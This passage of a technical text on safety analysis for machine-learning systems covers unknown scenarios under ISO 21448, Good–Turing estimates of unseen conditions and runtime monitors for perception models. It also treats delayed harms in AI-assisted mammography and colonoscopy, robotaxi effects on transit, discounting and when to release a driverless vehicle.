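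Other conditions lie inside the domain but are almost or entirely missing from the data, such as a rare European sign that appears in only a few training images. Hodge and colleagues distinguish this from a sign that the model never learned because engineers chose the training settings with the best overall score. More pictures should help with the rare sign but may not help with the unlearned one. The fault may also lie outside the detector. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that crashed into the rear half of an articulated bus it was following. The robotaxi had detected both halves of the bus, but its tracking system ignored the rear half.

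Conditions can also change after release. A camera mounting may work loose and blur the pictures, a winter may bring more fog than the designers expected, or a city may change its traffic rules. Fog changes how a pedestrian looks in the pictures but not the right answer, which statisticians call a covariate shift. A new traffic rule can change the right answer itself. Retraining on newer data does not always restore safety because, as Richens and colleagues proved, the training objective may still favour needlessly harmful actions.

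Which of these cases applies can depend on how the developer words the domain. If the developer excluded snow, it is outside the domain, and the vehicle needs a way to recognise it and stop. If the developer allowed all weather but trained the detector only on dry roads, snow is a gap in the data, and the detector needs more training data.

### Known and unknown scenarios in ISO 21448

Most of the method in ISO 21448 is a search for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. The current edition (ISO, 2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. The triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, and the weakness it exposes is called a functional insufficiency.

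The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they cause hazardous behaviour. The examples in the table are for the city vehicle.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A man uses a marked crossing in daylight, and tests show that the vehicle stops | Low sun hides a pedestrian from the camera, and engineers have reproduced the miss |
| Unknown | A stilt-walker crosses and the detector would find her, but nobody has tried it | A man crosses carrying a large mirror and the detector would miss him, but nobody has tried it |

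According to Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, the standard requires the analyst to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly. If the risk is too high, engineers change the system, for example so that the vehicle avoids east-facing streets at sunrise. For unknown hazardous scenarios, the developer has to show through statistical testing that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria "with sufficient confidence". Testers can search for such scenarios by varying speeds, positions and weather, either systematically or at random.

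The analyst also has to allow for triggering conditions and dangerous situations that tend to coincide. Suppose the sun is low for 5% of driving time and people are crossing ahead for 10% of it. If the two were independent, they would coincide 0.5% of the time. But if low sun comes at rush hour, when people are crossing 25% of the time, they coincide 1.25% of the time, and the estimate that assumes independence is too low by a factor of 2.5.

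Discovering a scenario moves it from unknown to known, but the number of discoveries is a poor measure of progress, as is the number of faults fixed. Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that the size of each category represents how many scenarios it contains, not their risk.

Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer (2023), in *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?*, found that the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, but no metric for how many hazardous scenarios exist or how often they occur. They also reviewed 159 papers on generating test scenarios and concluded that existing techniques do not meet the standard's requirements. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) argues that if triggering events have a heavy-tailed distribution, with many kinds that are each very rare, finding enough of them to be highly confident may cost more than any developer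 can afford.

### Estimating the share of the unseen

Analysts can estimate how much they have not seen by counting what they have seen only once. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. If n is the number of observations and f₁ is the number of types that occur exactly once among them, then

share of future observations that belong to unseen types ≈ f₁ / n.

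Suppose a fleet logs 10,000 encounters with other road users and engineers sort them into types, such as "cyclist at night in rain". If 40 types occur exactly once, the estimated chance that the next encounter will be of a new type is 40/10,000 = 0.4%. This is because, if one encounter were removed from the log at random, the chance that its type would be absent from the other 9,999 is 40 in 10,000, and the fleet's next encounter is in almost the same position as the one removed.

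At one encounter a minute, a vehicle would meet an unseen type about every four hours. This estimate has sampling error. If another 20 types occurred exactly twice, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.2% to 0.6%.

A small unseen share can matter a great deal. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, split a model's accuracy into a part for well-covered types and a part for the rest. The same split works for misses. If the detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians in familiar types and, at a guess, half of those in unseen types, its overall miss rate is

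0.996 × 0.001 + 0.004 × 0.5 = 0.003.

The unseen 0.4% of encounters would triple the miss rate.

More driving reduces the unseen share slowly if it is spread over many rare types. Suppose the 0.4% consists of 400 types that each occur once in 100,000 encounters. Another 10,000 encounters would reveal about 38 of them and leave the share at 0.36%. Cutting it to 0.04% would take about 230,000 encounters.

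The estimate also depends on how finely the analyst divides the types. Pal and colleagues sorted 1,533 five-second recordings from body-worn motion sensors. Sorting by activity gave 14 types, adding the sensor's tilt gave 44, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. Finer sorting put a larger share of recordings in types with few examples. The unseen share can range from zero, if every encounter is classed as "a road user", to 100%, if every observation is treated as unique. Analysts should therefore divide types only by features that could plausibly change the component's output, and report the result for at least two levels of detail.

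Good–Turing also assumes that observations are drawn independently from the conditions of use. The recordings in *Blind-Spot Mass* came from two people and overlapped, because a new one started every two and a half seconds. A rare movement would often appear in two recordings and so not be counted as a type seen once, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate for the city vehicle would have the same problem if engineers counted camera frames instead of encounters, because a single stilt-walker would appear in hundreds of frames.

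Pal and colleagues report that about 95% of use falls into types with fewer than five examples, both for motion data and for 275 hospital admissions sorted by diagnosis. The match is weak evidence for the general property of machine learning they infer from it, because they divided the motion data more finely for this comparison, and a different division would have given a different figure. They also estimated each type's probability from its share of the sample, which assigns zero to types that never appeared, so the 95% measures thin coverage and is not a Good–Turing estimate of the probability of unseen types.

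Even a sound estimate covers only the conditions that produced the log, so it doesn't account for changes after release. It also doesn't measure how dangerous the unseen types are. Pal and colleagues offer a version that multiplies the probability of each thinly covered type by a risk weight, for instance 0.2 for walking and 1 for a fall. However, an analyst can choose these weights only for types that someone has thought to list.

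### Preparing for the worst of several conditions

An analyst who can list the possible conditions but not their probabilities can compare designs by their worst result. Varshney and Alemzadeh write θ for whatever is uncertain about the conditions of use, R(h, θ) for the risk of model h under those conditions, and R*(θ) for the risk of the best possible model if θ were known. They suggest choosing the model that minimises the largest excess risk,

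max over θ of [R(h, θ) − R*(θ)].

We subtract R*(θ) because some conditions are dangerous for any model. Without the subtraction, the comparison would depend mostly on the harshest condition, even if no design could do much about that condition. An alternative is to minimise the largest ratio, R(h, θ)/R*(θ). The difference corresponds to an engineer's safety margin, and the ratio to a safety factor.

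The table compares two detectors, with invented figures for expected harm per million kilometres.

| Weather | Best possible | Detector trained mostly on dry roads | Detector trained on all weather equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 1 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Rain | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Snow | 6 | 12 | 8 |
| Largest excess | – | 6 | 2 |
| Largest ratio | – | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The all-weather detector is better when measured by excess risk, but the dry-road detector is better when measured by ratio. Excess risk seems better for a safety analysis because it measures additional harm, whereas a ratio can give great weight to a condition in which hardly anyone gets hurt.

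Choosing a detector by its worst case can increase average harm. If the city has 90% dry weather, 9% rain and 1% snow, the dry-road detector causes 1.3 units of harm per million kilometres and the all-weather detector 2.6. In a city with only dry weather and snow, the all-weather detector would be better only if more than about 26% of driving took place in snow. An analyst who has weather records should use them to calculate average harm. The worst case is more useful when nobody knows the proportions, as with a new city or a sensor that may degrade. It also protects only against conditions on the analyst's list, so a man carrying a mirror affects the result only if someone included that case.

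### Runtime monitors and how to score them

Engineers can also try to recognise unknown conditions as they occur rather than list them in advance. In the simplest version, the reject option, a model declines to answer when its confidence is low and a person decides instead. Varshney and Alemzadeh warn that confidence is usually measured as distance from the boundary between two answers, which is fairly meaningless where the model had no training examples. They recommend that a person examine every case with a rare combination of features. A radiologist has time to do this, but a moving car needs an automatic response, such as stopping, because a person can't examine the case in time.

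A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches the learned one and rejects outputs it judges unsafe. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, score monitors by three quantities. Let S be a safety score for what happens after an output, and M a score for how well the system does its job. Averaged over the conditions of use,

safety gain = S(model with monitor) − S(model alone)

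residual hazard = S(perfect model) − S(model with monitor)

availability cost = M(model alone) − M(model with monitor).

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the model without a monitor.

The scores become simple proportions if each wrong output the system accepts counts as one unit of hazard and each correct output the monitor rejects counts as one unit of lost availability. Suppose a model processes 1,000 pictures and gets 100 wrong.

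| | Monitor rejects | Monitor accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Model is wrong | 60 | 40 |
| Model is right | 90 | 810 |

The safety gain is 60/1,000 = 0.06, the residual hazard is 40/1,000 = 0.04 and the availability cost is 90/1,000 = 0.09. The monitor detects 60% of the errors, but 60% of its alarms are false.

Scores for single images can be misleading about the whole system. Guerin and colleagues simulated a car that brakes when a pedestrian steps out between parked vehicles. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and noise. The monitor stopped the car when image contrast fell too low or when a detection appeared too suddenly to be plausible. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of only 0.065 when scored on detection errors.

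The same monitor looked much worse when scored on what happened to the car and the pedestrian. Without it, 15% of the runs ended in an accident, and it prevented half of those. It also cut the time the car spent moving by 80%, because one rejected frame stopped the car for the rest of the run. It may prevent fewer accidents with a real car, since the simulated car could stop instantly.

A monitor can also cause harm. Guerin and colleagues tested one on a drone that can no longer determine its position and must choose a place to land. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, possibly over a road. The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 when scored on how well it rejected unsafe candidates, but 0.108 when scored on where the drone would finally land, and for some images the latter gain was negative. The city vehicle faces a similar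 problem, because stopping in a live traffic lane may be more dangerous than continuing with a doubtful detection.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

An input's similarity to the training data is an imperfect guide to whether a model will handle it correctly. A pedestrian detector may correctly detect the first person on stilts it encounters, yet miss an ordinary pedestrian in a picture much like thousands it trained on. Many monitors nevertheless look for out-of-distribution inputs, on the assumption that a model works on data like its training data and fails on other data. *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* applies a similar idea to ISO 21448, giving inputs outside the training distribution as an example of unknown unsafe situations.

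In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how much this matters by simulating a perfect detector of unusual inputs. They had built the test sets, so they knew which images were unusual and could reject exactly those. They used two neural networks and 27 combinations of ordinary and unusual images. The unusual images contained unfamiliar kinds of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or included small changes designed to fool the network.

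In most of the tests, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because the network had made them on ordinary images. It also rejected many altered images that the network had classified correctly. In one example, a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80% after a moderate change in brightness. A monitor that treats all those images as unusual discards four correct answers for every wrong one. There is also no obvious level of brightness at which an image becomes unusual.

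A detector of unusual inputs could miss a much larger share of the network's errors in use than in such tests, because unusual inputs are rarer in use. Suppose 100 of 10,000 images show something new, and the network is wrong on all of them and on 5% of the other 9,900. It makes 595 errors, and a perfect detector of unusual inputs catches only 100 of them, or 17%.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that developers should judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches. When they judged six existing monitors this way, the ranking changed. They also raised the share of errors one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, without more false alarms, by leaving out the training images that the network had misclassified. Detecting unusual inputs is still useful where no labelled examples of failure exist, but a good score for detecting them is not evidence that the remaining outputs are safe.

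### Three monitors on a landing approach

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) combined three kinds of monitor in an aviation experiment. They trained a neural network to find the runway in simulated pictures taken from an approaching aircraft. The training pictures showed 22 runways, and the 2,212 test pictures showed 79 others. Before training, they discarded 36% of the available training pictures because these were outside the operational design domain.

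The monitors worked in sequence:

- The domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and attitude with the permitted approach, which extends about three nautical miles from the runway.
- The input monitor measured each picture's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges, and rejected values that were extreme compared with the training pictures.
- The model monitor compared values inside the network with the ranges typical of its correct detections.

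A picture counted as an error if the network missed the runway, placed the box too inaccurately or reported a runway that wasn't there. The last column of the table, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of rejected pictures on which the network was wrong.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among rejected pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | – |
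| Domain | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 22% |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 21% |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 38% |
| Domain and model | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 24% |

Together the monitors caught 48% of the errors (0.097/0.202) and reduced availability by about 0.3. Dario and colleagues regard the monitors as complementary because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains, but judge the availability too low for safety-critical systems.

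The results look less favourable in the last column. The network was wrong on 20% of all pictures, so if a monitor rejected pictures at random, about 20% of its rejections would be correct. The domain and input monitors did hardly better. All three monitors together rejected 41% of the pictures and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting the same number at random would have caught 41%. The network was still wrong on 18% of the pictures that the monitors accepted.

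This comparison is somewhat unfair to the domain monitor, which is meant to enforce the domain's limits. A correct detection outside those limits may be luck, and the developer has no evidence that detection is reliable there. Only the model monitor clearly identified errors on these ordinary test pictures.

The evidence for the input monitor was stronger on pictures that the researchers had deliberately degraded. The next table shows the shares of wrong and right outputs that each monitor rejected, calculated from some of the researchers' results.

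| Degradation | Network wrong | Input monitor rejects (wrong / right) | Model monitor rejects (wrong / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium fog | 26% | 76% / 79% | 22% / 12% |
| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% / 100% | 22% / 20% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 16% / 22% | 16% / 18% |
| Severe noise | 82% | 100% / 100% | 6% / 46% |

The input monitor rejected every picture with medium defocus blur or severe noise, which is reasonable if the camera has failed. It accepted most pictures with frosted blur, although the network was wrong on 39% of them. The model monitor almost stopped working under severe noise, probably because the noise disturbed the network's internal values, which the monitor also used. A monitor that shares a network's inputs and internal values can fail together with it, as can two copies of a detector that share a camera.

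All these figures are for single pictures. An aircraft takes many pictures during an approach, and the experiment did not measure how often the monitors would interrupt a landing or let through several errors in a row. To estimate harm from the residual hazard of 0.105, an analyst would need those two rates and a test set with each kind of picture in the same proportion as in real approaches.

### Whether to put a number on the unknown

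Some analysts would leave harm from unseen conditions out of the calculation, because any figure for it is partly invented. The Good–Turing share depends on how analysts define the types of condition, and the danger of an unseen type is a guess. Adding such a figure to a carefully measured crash rate makes the total look more reliable than it is.

Leaving unseen conditions out of the total is the same as assuming that they contribute zero. Zero is also a guess, and a poor one, because when 40 types of condition each appear only once in a log, others very likely exist. Leaving them out also rewards the developer who tested least, because fewer hazards are found in a short test.

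The objection is right about adding a guess to a measured rate, and the reply is right about omission. An analyst can respect both by calculating how dangerous the unseen conditions would have to be to change the decision. Suppose known hazards injure one person per million encounters, the limit is three per million, and 0.4% of encounters are of unseen types. The fleet stays within the limit as long as an unseen encounter injures someone less than

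(2 / 1,000,000) / 0.004 = 1 time in 2,000.

With an unseen share of 0.2% or 0.6%, the threshold would be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 3,000.

Testers could gather evidence about that threshold by inventing new types of encounter and staging 6,000 of them in simulation. If nobody gets hurt, the zero-event bound gives a 95% upper limit of 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000. This supports the decision only if the invented types are as difficult as the ones the fleet will meet, and the analyst has to state that assumption because nobody can check it before release. If the threshold looks doubtful, the developer can narrow the domain or lower the speed limit, which reduces harm from many conditions without anyone having to identify them. The same zero-event calculation is useful for measured conditions with only a few observations, such as the 67 crowded frames in the lidar case.

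After release, the manufacturer can check the estimate against data from the fleet. The 2022 edition of ISO 21448 added a clause on the operation phase, and according to Reichenbächer and colleagues the manufacturer has to define a monitoring process before the vehicle goes on sale. Vehicles can record events such as emergency reactions, unexpected takeovers by the driver and unplanned stops. If the unseen share is 0.4%, about 40 of the next 10,000 encounters should be of new types. If the fleet logs 120, either the original log was unrepresentative or the city has changed, and the analyst should recalculate the threshold with the higher share. At 1.2%, the threshold falls from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 6,000, and the 6,000 staged encounters are no longer enough to support the decision.

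## Weighing near-term and long-term harm

An analyst has to decide whether harm that appears late belongs in the safety analysis and, if so, how to compare it with immediate harm. A vehicle that hits someone leaves a record within minutes. But if a program helps a radiologist read a mammogram and both miss a small tumour, nobody may know for two years, and the patient's doctors may never re-examine the original mammogram.

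### The immediacy requirement

Varshney and Alemzadeh would leave out much delayed harm. They first ask whether the "immediate human costs" of an outcome exceed the severity threshold. In one of their examples, a system shows someone an advertisement for a lower-paying job instead of a better one. That person may have a lower quality of life years later, but Varshney and Alemzadeh do not regard a "delayed and only hypothetical consequence" as a safety issue.

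The requirement keeps the analysis manageable. Nearly every product could eventually contribute to some harm, and a team that had to trace every such path would have little time left for immediate hazards such as brake failure.

Delay alone can't justify the exclusion, though. Varshney and Alemzadeh treat loan approval as an application with safety problems, and one of their cases is loans for solar panels in rural India. A family wrongly refused a loan loses little at first but a good deal over the following years. A missed tumour also does most of its damage later. The job advertisement seems to differ mainly because any single advertisement matters little and nobody has shown that it harms anyone.

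The exclusion also fits awkwardly with their aim of reducing epistemic uncertainty about severe outcomes. If a delayed outcome would be severe, not knowing whether it will happen is a reason to investigate it.

Someone could also defend the requirement with two reasons that Varshney and Alemzadeh don't give. Delayed effects usually have many causes, so attributing them to one component is guesswork. There is also often time to correct them. The strength of these reasons depends on the kind of delayed harm.

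### Uncertain effects: cancers found earlier

An effect that is uncertain for each person may still be measurable in a large group. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned almost 106,000 Swedish women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In one group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other, an AI system marked suspicious areas and sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists, depending on risk.

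The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening, or within two years of the last one. The counts in the table come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
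| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| All cancers | 420 | 355 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. The interval-cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. Gommers and colleagues set out to show that AI-supported screening was at most 20% worse on this measure, and the result narrowly met that limit. The data therefore don't establish ecancer's claim that the AI "reduces" later diagnoses by 12%. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types, 43 against 59, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in nine.

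The share of cancers found at screening is a surrogate measure, an early result used in place of the later outcome that matters, here whether women live longer or avoid harsh treatment. It can improve without any benefit to patients. The AI group had 65 more diagnosed cancers in total, although random assignment should have made the two groups alike. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably due to women in the other group having similar tumours that had not been found after two years.

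Some of those tumours would have grown until a later screening found them, and finding them early is a benefit. Others would never have caused the woman problems, so finding them is overdiagnosis and leads to treatment she didn't need. Both kinds count as successes under the surrogate measure. Removing all 65 from the AI group lowers its share from 80.5% to 76.9% (273/355), which eliminates more than half of the improvement.

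Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, notes that the trial's analyses did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, considers detecting the extra cancers a real benefit, because most were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. These features are encouraging, but a tumour that would never have caused trouble can also have them. Later screening rounds should help to show whether the extra cancers were overdiagnosed. If the AI only found cancers sooner, its group should have about 65 fewer of them in later years, whereas overdiagnosis would not lead to such a drop.

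Analysts who exclude delayed harm as hypothetical would, to be consistent, also have to exclude nearly all the benefit of screening. That benefit is delayed too, and in this trial nobody has measured it in lives. If analysts counted only immediate effects, they would find that screening takes time, causes some false alarms, and does almost nothing else. An analysis that includes late and uncertain benefits should also include late and uncertain harms.

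### Effects with many causes: passengers who leave the bus

Koopman and Widen list a delayed harm that would not appear in any robotaxi's crash record. Travelling by car is far more dangerous than travelling by bus or train, so a robotaxi that is as safe as a human driver makes travel more dangerous for anyone who would otherwise take the bus. They base this argument on general accident statistics and do not measure how many passengers switch.

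Over ten years, the death rate per passenger-mile in cars and other light vehicles was more than 20 times the rate in buses and 17 times the rate in passenger trains, according to the National Academies' *Critical Issues in Transportation for 2024 and Beyond* (2024).

Set the death rate on a bus at B = 1 and the rate in a human-driven car at C = 20, and let R be the rate in a robotaxi. If a share s of robotaxi travel replaces bus travel and the rest replaces car travel, total deaths rise when

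s > (C − R) / (C − B).

| Robotaxi's death rate compared with cars | R | Share of bus travel above which deaths rise |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 20 | 0% |
| 10% lower | 18 | 11% |
| 50% lower | 10 | 53% |
| 80% lower | 4 | 84% |
| 95% lower | 1 | Never |

The objection is therefore strongest against a robotaxi that is only slightly safer than a human driver. If the robotaxi's rate were 80% lower than a human driver's, its direct effect would be harmful only if more than five in six of its passenger-miles came from buses.

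The indirect effect could be larger. Koopman and Widen warn that losing passengers could erode the funding of public transport. If ten of a bus route's 100 regular passengers switch to robotaxis with R = 4, their added risk is 10 × 3 = 30 units. If the city then closes the route and 30 of the remaining passengers start driving, they add 30 × 19 = 570 units, nineteen times as much, without using robotaxis.

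These sums use national rates, which include fast rural roads where few robotaxis operate and cover only people inside the vehicles. They also don't account for the time robotaxis drive without passengers, which protects nobody and still puts pedestrians at risk. Streetsblog (2026) describes a study of California's first thousand days of commercial service that found robotaxis spend about as much time empty as ordinary taxis do.

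The answer can also change with the severity of the harm counted. USAFacts' *Is flying safer than driving?* gives 0.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American buses in 2024 and 0.19 on trains, but 54.3 injuries on buses and 6.4 on trains. Moving passengers from buses to trains would therefore appear to reduce injuries but increase deaths.

Some switching from transit to robotaxis may do good. *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026), a law review article, suggests that robotaxis could compete on time and cost with suburban and rural transit that runs infrequently and carries few people. They could also serve some people who cannot drive. A nearly empty bus endangers pedestrians as much as a full one, so its risk per passenger is higher than average.

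Transit use also depends on fares, fuel prices and how many people work from home, so an analyst could rarely attribute a particular death to robotaxis. This is a limitation, but immediate harm can have several causes too, as the pedestrian dragging in San Francisco did. The analyst can instead measure how many riders switch from transit to robotaxis and calculate the resulting harm. An operator could ask passengers how they would otherwise have travelled, or open its service in some districts a year before others and compare bus use between them. Studies of ride-hailing with human drivers have found mixed effects on transit use, so a figure from one city may not apply to another.

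Other harm grows with the number of vehicles. Koopman and Widen asked what a fleet would do if a disaster cut its communications, and on 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco gave a partial answer. Robotaxis stopped in groups on city streets, and emergency dispatchers faced long waits for help. In comments to the state commission that regulates the service, San Francisco cited three reports of robotaxis directly affecting the fire department's response, and warned that its records could not show the full extent of the problem. A single stalled vehicle would have been a nuisance, but multiplying its rate of obstruction by the fleet size underestimates the harm, because vehicles that stop for the same reason stop together and block the routes around each other.

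### Effects that can be corrected: skill in colonoscopy

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer over several years. Software can mark suspected growths on the screen. A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues measured how well experienced doctors did without the software, before and after they began using it routinely. Sánchez reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of unassisted procedures before and 22.4% after, a relative drop of about a fifth.

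The study compared periods before and after the software arrived, but other things also changed between them. Venet Osmani, an expert in clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Tired or hurried doctors might have missed more adenomas even without the software.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the loss of skill lasts. Thirteen Norwegian doctors carried out 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

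| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times what they had been before, with a 95% interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The fall that Budzyń and colleagues observed is equivalent to an odds ratio of 0.73, just outside that interval. The comparison is rough, because the two studies counted different growths and some of the inexperienced doctors did few procedures in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss in the earlier study may be temporary, since its doctors were still using the software in their other procedures.

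This supports the claim that people can correct a delayed harm, but it is less reassuring than it seems. A hospital most needs its doctors' unassisted skill on the day the software fails, when they will have been using the software all week. The earlier study is closer to that situation than the Norwegian one.

Whether the loss of skill causes net harm depends on how often doctors work without the software. In the two randomised trials that Sánchez describes, the software raised adenoma detection by roughly 9 to 14 percentage points. If detection rises by 9 points with the software and falls by 6 without it, patients are worse off on average only if more than 9/15 = 60% of procedures are unassisted. For doctors like the experienced Norwegians, who gained nothing from the software, any loss of skill would be a net harm.

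These are again surrogate measures. The software's advantage in one trial came mostly from small adenomas, and neither trial measured cancer or deaths. According to *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy*, large studies now under way are needed to determine whether better detection reduces either.

Having time to correct a harm helps only if somebody notices the harm. If a program reads a million scans a year and makes a harmful error in one of every 10,000, and the harm takes two years to become visible, the program will have harmed 200 people by the time the first patient falls ill. With a ten-year delay, which could happen with a missed adenoma, the number would be 1,000. If a fleet of vehicles had the same error rate but its errors caused immediate crashes, people would notice the problem within days.

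Analysts should report reversible and irreversible harm separately. Suppose two programs each put ten more people a year into an equally bad condition, and the developer withdraws both after three years. With the first program, everyone recovers on withdrawal, so the total harm is 30 + 20 + 10 = 60 person-years. With the second, the condition lasts for 20 years, so the total is 30 × 20 = 600 person-years. A forecast for the first year would show ten people affected by each program.

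Many harms fall between these extremes. A closed bus route can reopen, although its former passengers may have bought cars by then. The next screening may find a missed tumour while it is still curable, or after it has spread. For such cases the analyst can state how long correction would take and how much harm would remain afterwards.

### Time horizons and discounting

The time horizon is the period over which the analyst adds up harm. In the mammography trial it was two years, which was long enough to count interval cancers but too short to count most deaths. A longer horizon includes more consequences but depends more on forecasts. Choosing a short horizon can be enough to determine the result, because a death on the last day counts in full while one a day later is excluded.

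Discounting makes the weight fall gradually. With a yearly discount rate r, a harm D that occurs t years from now counts as

D / (1 + r)ᵗ.

At an annual discount rate of 3%, a death ten years away counts as 0.74 of a death today, and one 30 years away as 0.41. At 7%, the figures are 0.51 and 0.13. Discounting therefore makes a vehicle flaw that kills people early look worse than a medical flaw that kills the same number decades later.

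People who favour discounting future lives often base their argument on the return that money earns. If preventing one death always costs $10 million, and money earns 3% a year after inflation, a government that invests $10 million for a year can then prevent 1.03 deaths. If it gives future lives full weight, it should wait, but the same reasoning applies every year, so it would never spend the money. Discounting lives at the same rate as money avoids this absurd result.

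Opponents of discounting reply that a death in 2056 is just as bad for the person who dies as a death in 2026. The argument about money shows that resources can grow, but it doesn't show that later lives matter less. An analyst can include that growth directly as a larger number of lives saved later.

Another argument for discounting is that forecasts can be wrong. If there is a 5% chance each year that a new technology replaces the fleet, the benefits expected in ten years have only a 60% chance of arriving. It seems better to state the chance of replacement explicitly than to include it in the discount rate, because people can then check it and because it may apply to the benefits but not the harms.

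The case against discounting is more convincing than the case for it when an analyst compares deaths with deaths and there is no budget that could be invested in the meantime. The disagreement may also not affect the decision. An analyst can report the undiscounted totals and the discount rate at which the decision would change, just as they can report the weight at which two detectors swap ranks.

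### When to release a vehicle

Consider a city where human drivers cause 100 deaths a year and a driverless system could replace all the drivers. If the system is released now, it will cause 110 deaths in its first year, and each year of use will lower the annual number by 10 until it reaches 50. If the developer instead spends four years improving the system through testing before release, it will cause 80 deaths in its first year and then improve with use in the same way.

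| Year | Release now | Hold back four years | Releasing now, total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 10 more deaths |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 10 more deaths |
| 3 | 90 | 100 | Equal |
| 4 | 80 | 100 | 20 fewer |
| 5 | 70 | 80 | 30 fewer |
| 6 | 60 | 70 | 40 fewer |
| 7 | 50 | 60 | 50 fewer |
| 8 to 10 | 50 a year | 50 a year | 50 fewer |
| Total | 710 | 760 | |

Over two years, releasing now leads to more deaths than waiting. Over three years the totals are equal, and over ten years releasing now leads to 50 fewer deaths. The two columns are the same after year 7, so extending the horizon further doesn't change this difference. Replacing human drivers sooner accounts for 20 of the 50 deaths avoided, and the head start in learning accounts for the other 30.

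Discounting reduces the advantage but does not eliminate it at ordinary rates. With first-year deaths counted in full, the advantage falls from 50 deaths to 44 at a rate of 3% and to 36 at 7%. It disappears only at about 69%, where a death two years from now would count for about a third of a death today.

The result is much more sensitive to learning. If the developer learned nothing from use, the released system would cause 110 deaths a year, or 1,100 in ten years. Holding the system back and improving it by testing alone would lead to 400 + 6 × 80 = 880 deaths. The break-even point is an improvement of about 7.3 deaths per year of use. At 8, releasing now results in 16 fewer deaths than holding back, but at 7 it results in 8 more.

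The starting figure matters just as much. If the system really causes 118 deaths in its first year instead of 110, and everything else stays the same, holding it back is better. Deaths are too rare for anyone to tell those two rates apart before release.

A public reaction could also reverse the result. Suppose deaths in the first year led the city to ban the system and return to human drivers for the other nine years. Total deaths would be 110 + 900 = 1,010. If the chance of a ban is p, the expected total for releasing now is 710 + 300p, which exceeds the 760 for waiting when p is above one in six. This assumes that waiting carries no risk of a ban.

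The city could also begin with a small fleet. If the system handles 1% of driving for two years, it adds only about 0.1 deaths in the first year instead of 10. If the small fleet learns as fast as a large one, the city can expand it in year 3, when the rate would be 90 deaths a year, and the ten-year total is about 700, lower than under either of the other plans. If it learns half as fast, the total is about 750, still slightly lower than if the city holds the system back.

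*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives a formula for a similar comparison when pausing the development of AI models, counting both the hazard during the pause and the hazard that the learning later removes. If research is equally productive at any time and its results stay useful, pausing to learn early is best. Waiting is better only if later research would be more productive and early knowledge would have gone out of date. For a vehicle, early knowledge might go out of date if the developer were about to replace the cameras, because recordings from the old ones would be less useful for training the new detector.

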